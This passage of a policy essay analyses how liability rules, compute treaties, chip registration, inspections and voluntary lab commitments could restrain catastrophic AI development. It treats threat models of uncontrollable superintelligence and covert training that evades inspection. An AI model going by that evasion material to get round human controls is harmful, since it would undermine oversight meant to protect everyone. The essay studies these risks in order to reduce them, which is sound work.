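Strict liability can work under summation if it falls on the party who can prevent failures most cheaply. The other party makes no effort because it is certain to be compensated, but this does no harm, since the first party should be making all the effort anyway. Under weakest-link, a party who makes no effort sets the level of protection for everybody. Varian finds that strict liability is generally inadequate in this case, but that a negligence rule can bring both parties up to the best level of effort.

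In the earlier example of two members with unequal costs, the second stops at 80 percent reliability, although 89.5 percent would be best for the pair. Suppose the court sets the standard at the effort that produces 89.5 percent, and the first member meets it. The second member's expected payoff is then:

| | Stops at 80% reliability | Meets the 89.5% standard |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.478 | 0.444 |
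| Negligence rule | 0.278 | 0.444 |

The negligence rule makes a second member who stops at 80 percent pay the first member's loss of 1 if the system fails, which happens 20 percent of the time, so meeting the standard becomes the better choice. Varian proves this for the general case. If x* is the effort the court requires, v₁ and v₂ are the two members' values and c₁ and c₂ their costs, then for any effort x₁ below x* the first member's gain from one more unit is

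(v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁) − c₁ > c₂

This is always positive, so each member benefits from raising effort up to the standard. Going further takes more effort and achieves nothing unless the other member does the same. Low effort by everyone can still be an equilibrium, but Varian notes that a legal standard gives people a focal point, an outcome each can expect the others to choose. The students whose effort fell to the lowest level in the laboratory had no comparable focal point.

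Due care could mean giving an AI agent a limited goal, a fixed budget and a stopping date. A tea shop owner whose agent caused an accident would then pay for the damage only if the owner had not met that standard.

Liability can deter an owner only if somebody is left to sue and the owner has enough to pay. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no court, plaintiff or defendant. MIRI's governance team writes that companies pushing toward superintelligence could make huge profits but are "not on the hook" for a disaster that kills all of humanity. Even a disaster that most people survive could cause far more damage than the defector can pay for. Suppose a maximizing agent has a one in 100,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If the tea shop is worth $500,000, its owner can't lose more than that in court, so the expected penalty is $5 a year,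 against an extra profit of $20,000.

Regulators therefore have to penalize this kind of risk before any harm occurs, by fining anyone who runs a maximizing agent. If inspectors catch 10 percent of violators each year, a fine above $200,000 would outweigh the owner's gain. If they catch only 1 percent, the fine would have to exceed $2 million, four times what the shop is worth. For this owner, fines work only if the chance of detection is above 4 percent. A due-care standard still defines what deployers must do, but inspections are also necessary.

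### Fewer people who could defect

Inspection is much easier when few people can defect. If each defector has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, 90 percent compliance among a million deployers leaves catastrophe almost certain. When only 50 operators have the hardware to run a dangerous agent, the yearly risk is 39 percent if none complies and 5 percent if 45 do.

Restricting materials doesn't work against every threat. The easy nuclear weapon that Bostrom imagines, for example, needs only materials that are everywhere. Advanced AI chips are closer to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors,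 and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that this manufacturing requires.

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team base a draft treaty on this bottleneck. The United States and China would lead it, other countries would join, and it could last for decades. The treaty bans the development of superintelligence and, because nobody can predict at what point a system becomes dangerous, also bans large steps toward it.

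The treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This limit is deliberately low, at about a third of what DeepSeek used for a model that was near the frontier in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, about 30 models had already used more than ten times the limit by 2025. Developers need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and smaller projects need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models.

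Owners of more than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent would have to keep them in registered facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate how long groups of chips of different sizes would take to reach the banned level, and set a target date for registering each size:

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registration target |
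|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their size, heat and power lines. Groups of 1,000 chips are harder to find, and groups of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. But smaller clusters also take longer to become dangerous. If this holds, inspectors can miss many of them without leaving much risk. Smallpox eradication lacked this advantage, because a case in a remote village could restart an epidemic as easily as one in a city.

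Authorities would find the rest through sales records, electricity data, interviews, undercover operations and rewards for owners who hand in their chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. Authorities could also limit the connections between chips, because training currently moves far more data between them than running a finished model does. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Each country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

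One weakness of the draft treaty is that such an inspection needs the agreement of every member of its executive council. At first the members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services as well. This would help, but spies are least likely to see inside a secret military site, where an inspection would be most useful.

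Smuggled chips are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In groups of 16, those chips would make 6,250 to 62,500 clusters, each small enough to escape registration. Each cluster would be slow by itself, so the danger depends on whether their owners could secretly combine them over the internet. The draft bans research into training methods that would make this easier, and MIRI's team discussed covert distributed training in a separate post in April 2026.

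### Holdouts without chips

MIRI's team warns that a single reckless project in a country outside the treaty could "nullify the caution and sacrifice" of every member, which seems to conflict with its claim that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker".

Controlling the chip supply is meant to reduce the risk from countries that don't sign the treaty. A country that has no advanced chips and can't buy or make them is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 150 countries stay out, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing one. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 78 percent. If chip controls cut each country's chance to one in 10,000, the combined chance falls to 1.5 percent. For the treaty to work, nearly all of the few countries that make advanced chips or have many of them must comply, while the others mainly have to remain unable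 to get them.

This inability should grow over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete, and members would stop selling replacements. Members would also monitor the chips they rent to outsiders over the internet. MIRI's team also proposes rewards for joining, such as access to the members' computing power, and penalties for staying out, such as import bans on AI services.

The essential members are the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, China would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because they are home to TSMC and ASML. Taiwan's political status makes its membership awkward, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections under a special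 arrangement without belonging to the underlying treaty.

MIRI's team wants its own agreement to have at least as much adherence as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Four such countries outside an AI agreement would pose a yearly risk of about 4 percent if p were 1 percent for each, and about 94 percent if p were 50 percent. On MIRI's own view of superintelligence, matching the nuclear treaty's adherence would be far from enough unless the countries outside the agreement also lacked chips.

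North Korea also shows how hard it is to keep a country in a treaty. A state could leave the AI treaty on 12 months' notice, but would first have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would make leaving pointless, but would also let each country cripple the other's AI industry.

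### Better algorithms and finished models

Chip limits weaken as programmers learn to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips two years today would take the same chips about 27 days in three years, and a single chip could do it within two years. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and eventually for home computers.

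The fall could be even faster, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post MIRI's team published in December 2025. If that rate is right, 16 chips would need only 12 days after one year. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

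The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. This ban is probably its most intrusive part. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments would interview them, keep track of where they live and work, place auditors in some organizations and pay for safer jobs. This preventive policing would cover thousands of people instead of billions, so it would be far less dangerous to liberty than making everyone wear a tag. But developing new ideas doesn't require a data center, so a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

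Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. MIRI's main view is that they can't control it, in which case survival is the better argument for accepting the loss of liberty.

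A more basic limitation for a restraint norm is that the treaty mostly controls the training of new models. People may keep running old ones, and anyone who has one can still give it a goal with no end. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models was obviously dangerous enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once running a model can cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control use as well, which would require more invasive monitoring. If the developer has published such a model, everyone with enough chips to run a copy becomes a possible defector. Chip controls can keep p from rising, but they can't lower it for models people already have.

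### Airstrikes on data centers

The treaty's penalties begin with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, and members can appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or would take too long, a member may sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. They cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

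Whether a strike makes the world safer depends on p and on how long the project would otherwise continue. Suppose bombing the last defector's data center has a 5 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war. If p is 1 percent a year, the strike reduces total risk only if the project would have continued for more than about five years. That threshold falls to weeks if p is 50 percent a year, and rises to more than 5,000 years if p is one in 100,000. MIRI's support for force therefore follows from its belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and governments that don't share this belief have good reason to reject the use of force.

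A country that is attacked might also retaliate. Treaty members promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but the target would probably be a country outside the treaty, which has made no such promise. Force is hardest to use against the United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, because an attack on a data center in either would risk war between nuclear powers.

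MIRI answers that states which understood the danger might attack each other even without a treaty, and that inspections and a procedure for disputes would give them alternatives. This seems right for governments that already agree about the danger, because they have less reason to act on suspicion if they can check each other's data centers. But a treaty that authorizes force could make things worse between governments that don't agree.

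### Waiting for political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and the version published in July 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), says the same. The treaty would require governments to give up useful technology, reveal sensitive information and impose losses on industry and investors. The United States would also give up its lead.

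China's political system may be another obstacle. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines *A Narrow Path*, a similar treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, and argues that the proposal would probably struggle in China because it rests on mistaken assumptions about how one-party states work. MIRI's draft differs in its details, but parts of it raise the same doubt. For example, it relies on whistleblowers to report secret government projects and on governments to protect them.

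MIRI replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public concern. That has happened with other policies, but while governments wait, chips spread and algorithms improve, so a later treaty would have to be more intrusive to achieve the same safety. Bostrom doubts that even obvious danger is enough. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

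MIRI therefore proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would promise not to use AI to attack power grids and other critical infrastructure, begin counting their chips, and fund research on inspection methods. Later they would set up direct lines between officials and warn each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The early steps require little sacrifice, and no one has to accept MIRI's estimate of the danger to support them. They would also help enforce a milder restraint norm, since inspectors need to know who has the chips under any rule.

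## Is restraint worth anything when only some comply?

No treaty or inspectorate enforces a restraint norm today, so anyone who complies now does so while others defect. A common argument is that complying under these conditions is pointless. If the least careful developer determines how much danger everyone faces, a careful one gives up profit without making anybody safer. Its restraint may even do harm by letting careless developers take the lead.

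Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, puts this argument in mathematical form. Each of N rivals chooses x_i, how loosely to control a new technology. Looser control makes the technology stronger, and rival i wins a prize with probability

x_i^α / Σx_j^α

where α (alpha) measures how decisive a technological edge is. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest rival's choice. A catastrophe costs everyone 1, and the prize is worth π_i to rival i.

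A rival who is stricter than the loosest one can improve its odds of winning, without adding any risk, by relaxing to the same level. In equilibrium, all rivals are therefore equally loose, at a level that depends only on the rival with the highest π, the one who most wants to win. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. That amounts to a π of zero, but his caution would have changed nothing if a rival had cared more about winning.

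For a level x to be stable, it must satisfy

((N − 1)/N²) × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

where π belongs to the most reckless rival and ε(x) is the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when control loosens by 1 percent. Suppose that chance is e^(−x) and the prize is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. With two rivals and α = 1, the risk in the best equilibrium is 2.4 percent. If α is 10, so that a 10 percent edge wins 72 percent of the time, the risk is 21 percent. A developer with no rivals would take no risk at all. Having more than two rivals helps, since a small edge is less likely to decide the contest. With ten rivals and α = 1, the risk is 0.9 percent.

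Competition can therefore undermine Hirshleifer's hope that people will free-ride least under the weakest-link rule. But this result depends on Polborn's assumption that everyone faces the same unknown danger level, which corresponds to fully shared failures. If each developer's systems can also fail in their own ways, a careful developer's restraint removes some risk even when others are reckless.

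### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling its models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

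Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, add that the framework lets the chief executive reject the recommendations of OpenAI's safety advisers. A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework about its legal duties in California and the European Union, in which it still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

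Whether OpenAI could relax its safeguards without increasing the overall risk depends on how developers' risks combine. If the least careful developer alone determines the overall risk, OpenAI can relax almost to that developer's level without adding any. Suppose instead that each developer poses a separate risk, and that one of six poses a 1 percent risk a year and the others 0.1 percent each. The total is 1.5 percent. If the five careful developers relax until they nearly match the sixth, the total rises to 5.9 percent.

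The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without sufficient protection. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Semafor cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

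Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on December 2. Anthropic argues in it that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies, in its view, would also no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

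Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has done so.

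Neither promise covers the situation the argument is about, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires evidence about every competitor. If there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all five qualify is 33 percent.

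### When customers move to defectors

If harms add up, the argument is wrong, though restraint can still achieve less than the compliance rate suggests, because compliers may lose business to defectors. Let λ (lambda) be the share of the harmful activity given up by compliers that reappears with defectors. Harm then falls by

c(1 − λ)

Suppose 1,000 maximizing agents each cost other people $1 million a year. If the deployers of 600 agents comply, $600 million of harm disappears. If defectors then expand and bring back 30 percent of that harm, or $180 million, the total still falls from $1 billion to $580 million, a drop of 42 percent.

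Defectors may also do more harm with the same business than the compliers would have done. If they do m times as much, the fall is c(1 − mλ). At 60 percent compliance, that gives:

| Share that moves to defectors (λ) | Change in harm, m = 1 | Change in harm, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −60% | −60% |
| 10% | −54% | −48% |
| 30% | −42% | −24% |
| 50% | −30% | 0% |
| 70% | −18% | +24% |

Restraint backfires only when mλ is above 1. If 30 percent of the activity moves to defectors, they would have to cause more than 3.3 times as much harm with it as the compliers did for this to happen.

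These values of λ are invented, and the real ones probably differ a lot between harms. If someone switches from an assistant that obeys robots.txt to one that ignores it, the whole unwanted request moves to the second assistant. Spam may shift to rivals much less, because a rival's maximizing agent was already sending as much as was useful.

The 400 remaining defectors in the $1 billion example each grow by 45 percent. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and its chance of doing so grows in proportion to its size, the expected number of catastrophes also falls by 42 percent. If p was originally 0.001 percent, the yearly risk drops from 1 percent to 0.58 percent. If p was originally 1 percent, the yearly risk stays above 99 percent, and the expected wait for a catastrophe only lengthens from about five weeks to nine.

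### Six months' head start

Under a weakest-link rule, restraint by the leaders can still buy time. Suppose any system above a certain level of ability would cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. If the leader pauses for s months and the nearest developer that keeps going is g months behind, the catastrophe comes later by

min(s, g)

Based on the catch-up times MIRI's governance team estimated in 2025, a two-year pause by all American developers would delay frontier AI development by six months, while the same pause by both countries would delay it by nearly two years. The gap between leaders and followers may have changed since then, and a pause can change it further. Followers learn from the leaders' products and published research, so they may slow down when the leaders stop, but customers and skilled staff may also move to the developers that continue.

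For a single company, the relevant gap is shorter because its closest rival may be another American company. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would merely change who leads, since "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It also said that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another.

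Five months later, Anthropic slowed down alone anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft.

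A leading developer that pauses indefinitely gives up its lead, but it keeps the lead if the pause is shorter than its margin over the nearest rival. If Anthropic were six months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would postpone the danger by the full six weeks and leave Anthropic ahead. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic and doesn't pause, the most advanced systems arrive no later, and the delay reduces only the risk from Anthropic's own model.

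Landymore also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This wait slows a developer more as its research speeds up. If each generation of models takes 90 days, adding 14 days cuts the pace by about 13 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to ten days, the same wait would cut the pace by 58 percent. However fast its research became, a developer that kept to the wait could not go through more than 26 generations a year.

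### Whether the careful should stay in front

Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 10 percent chance, independently. The total risk is 11.8 percent with both in the race, and it falls to 10 percent if the careful developer drops out and nothing else changes. But if the careful developer was using its lead to make others safer, losing that lead makes matters worse.

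The careful developer's presence may lower the rival's risk, however, for example by producing safety techniques the rival adopts or better defenses against the rival's agents. If a is the careful developer's own risk and b the risk its rival would pose alone, staying in the race makes the world safer only if it brings the rival's risk below

(b − a) / (1 − a)

In this example, that is about 8.2 percent, so the careful developer has to remove nearly a fifth of its rival's risk to make up for its own.

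Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the company does more good than that. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic can set off a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety techniques and practices. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the added competition makes the rival more reckless, raising its chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 12 percent, the careful developer's presence raises the total to 13.8 percent. Outsiders have little basis for estimating either effect, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer.

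The formula does count against matching a rival's low standards to keep up. If the careful developer lets its risk rise to 10 percent, a equals b, and its presence is worthwhile only if it reduces the rival's risk to zero. The case for staying in the lead is therefore strongest for a developer that keeps its safeguards.

### Six companies and their auditors

Two schemes from late 2026 involve restraint by some developers. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord isn't specifically about systems that surpass humans. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed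 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The six do not include China's developers or the deployers who rent the companies' models. But the teams and auditors could reduce the risk of accidents inside the companies. The July attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests and went on for days before anyone there understood it, a failure that a competent auditor might have warned about. This benefit doesn't require everyone to take part, because each company that improves its controls lowers its own contribution to the total risk.

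The accord could also make deployers' agents safer, because many of them run on the same few companies' models. Suppose 800 of 1,000 deployers use models from companies in the accord, and better controls there halve those agents' chance of causing a catastrophe. If p was 0.001 percent before the controls, the yearly risk across all 1,000 deployers falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. If p was 1 percent, the yearly risk is still 99.8 percent. An audit of a developer's internal controls also gives the tea shop's owner no reason to choose a sales target at which the agent should stop.

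### A limit based on predicting text

The second scheme is a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published on November 30. They want what OpenAI calls "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would let developers pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that "every frontier lab" should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than lose human control. So far the proposal is a non-binding invitation.

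Developers need a common measure to set shared limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity generally goes with a more capable model, so each developer would promise not to go below a common perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

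Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. It is also easy to game, and it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

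The last drawback is that displacement can also happen inside a single company. If the first stage of training produced 60 percent of progress, a limit stopped all of that progress, and extra reinforcement learning recovered 30 percent of the loss, total progress would slow by 42 percent. That slowdown would be useful, but it would fall well short of a ceiling on capability.

Partial adoption of the limit would help less than partial adoption of the accord. The limit is meant to keep anyone from building a system too powerful to control, and a single developer that ignored it could build one. If all American developers joined and China's did not, the limit might delay such a system by about six months once it began to constrain development. A longer delay would require China's participation, as does MIRI's proposed treaty.

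| | White House accord | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six named companies | Any frontier developer that accepts |
| Who is not | Other developers, including China's, and deployers | Developers that decline, and deployers |
| What it restrains | How developers run their own operations | How capable new models become |
| Risk it could reduce | Accidents in development, and flaws that many agents share | Catastrophe from one much stronger system |
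| Effect of partial compliance | Risk falls roughly by the share covered | Delay until the first outsider catches up |

Both schemes restrain developers and the capability of their models far more than they restrain deployers and the goals they set. A million deployers could keep giving maximizing goals to models that pass every audit and stay below every limit. Harms that add up from ordinary use, such as the loss of human influence over institutions, would continue much as before.

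### Reasons to go first

A developer or deployer who adopts restraint before others can show that it is workable. According to GovAI, companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers could require what some companies already did, which is easier than defending new rules against the objection that nobody can meet them. If a few tea shops used bounded agents for a year and stayed in business, that would be the same kind of evidence that a restraint norm is workable.

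Going first also makes it easier to ask others for the same promise. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer view of its position. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's, calling this a response in kind. In another example, from Amodei, Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and the White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry. The commitment at least made it harder to dismiss a request that others do the same, though the order of events doesn't prove that it led to the accord's position.

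Amodei also describes pressure that works through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure has limits, since Anthropic's early pledge to pause did not bring enough matching pledges to keep Anthropic from dropping it.

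Some developers would rather have government help than rely on example. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would all gain from slowing down together but fear doing so alone. But it also reports that OpenAI had just paused its own training because of the Hugging Face breach, without waiting for anyone else.

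When some deployers comply early, complying can become the better choice for others. If p is 1 percent, the tea shop's owner does better by complying only if fewer than about 160 others defect. So if 200 others are defecting and 50 of them start to comply, the owner's best choice changes to complying. The owner has to know about the 50, so early compliers have a reason to publish their agents' limits and let others check them. If p is one in 100,000, the owner would defect either way.

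The remaining reason for going first holds even if nobody follows. Suppose six developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If one stops doing whatever makes its systems dangerous and the other five change nothing, the combined yearly risk falls from 5.9 to 4.9 percent. The reduction is smaller if some of the danger comes from flaws that all six share, and it disappears only if all of the danger does.
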